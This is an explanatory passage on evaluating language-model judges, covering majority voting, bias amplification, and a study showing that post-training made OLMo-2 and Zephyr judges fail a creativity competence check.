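Asking an untuned judge the same question many times and taking the majority verdict is a better test of what it knows. A judge that guesses at random will still be right only 50% of the time. But if a judge picks the right answer 60% of the time on a given pair, and its errors are independent, the majority of five verdicts will be right 68% of the time, and the majority of several hundred will almost always be right.

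Voting can't correct a consistent bias, though, because it amplifies whichever way the judge already leans. Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of picking the preferred answer on 70 pairs. On another 30, the preferred answer is the shorter one, and the judge's bias toward longer answers reduces the chance to 40%. A single verdict per pair will be right 54% of the time on average. With enough votes, the judge will get all 70 pairs right and all 30 wrong, for an accuracy of 70%.

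Yue and colleagues decided against majority voting because it can miss problems that a model solves only occasionally. That is an advantage when testing a judge, because even a judge that guesses is sometimes right.

Voting also helps trained judges. Liu and colleagues raised their judge's average accuracy from 67.9% to 70.6% by adding up the scores from eight evaluations, and to 71.0% with 32. They then trained a second model to recognise evaluations likely to be wrong. Leaving out the half that this model rated worst brought the average to 72.8%. The second model had learned from correct labels, so it could help with errors that voting alone would repeat.

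J1 gained less from voting. With 32 evaluations per pair, the larger judge's accuracy rose from 72.9% to 73.7% on PPE Correctness and from 66.3% to 67.0% in predicting people's votes. The main comparison doesn't use voting for the untuned Llama. If 32 votes brought it close to the trained judge, the training would mostly have made the model's verdicts steadier. A large remaining gap would mean that training had changed which answer the model favoured on many pairs, perhaps by getting it to check more carefully.

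### When training breaks a question

Training can also make a judgement harder to get from a model. Nik Khah and Bahreini's *Is the Judge Its Twin?* follows two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through each stage of post-training. At every stage, the models wrote very short stories and judged the other family's stories.

Training changed the models' writing much more clearly than their judgement. The researchers measured how surprising each story was using the probability that the other family's base model gave each token. On average, stories by the trained OLMo-2 models were 7.0% to 9.2% less surprising than those by their own base model, and stories by the trained Zephyr models were 24% to 25% less surprising than those by theirs.

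When the researchers asked the trained models to judge which of two stories was better, no model's estimated preference for the more predictable story had risen by as much as one percentage point. The test used only ten writing prompts, so the true increase could be up to about five points for the pairs that differed most.

The competence check paired stories with copies whose words were in random order. To pass, a judge had to choose the intact story at least 80% of the time. The trained judges failed when asked which story was "more creative". The table shows how often each judge chose the intact story.

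| Judge | Asked which is "more creative" | Asked which is "better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base model | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2 after fine-tuning on example answers | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2 after all post-training | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr base model | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr after fine-tuning on example answers | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr after all post-training | 40% | 98% |

After fine-tuning on example answers, Zephyr confidently chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. The researchers suspect it had come to treat "creative" as meaning "unusual". The trained OLMo-2 models mostly picked whichever story came first.

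When asked which was better, the trained models could still distinguish a story from a jumble of words, so post-training hadn't removed that ability, even though it no longer showed in their answers to one question. It is less clear whether they could still judge creativity, because choosing the better of a story and a jumble doesn't require it. When asked about creativity, the final OLMo-2 judge was also more influenced by the length and order of the stories than its base model was.

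The check used only 60 pairs per judge, and larger models may not fail it. But it shows that a comparison between prompting and tuning can mislead when the model has already been through post-training. Suppose a developer asks the fine-tuned Zephyr model which text is more creative, and it scores 13%, then 90% after tuning on a few hundred labels. The labels would seem to have taught it to recognise a story, but the base model had scored 88% on the same question before any post-training.
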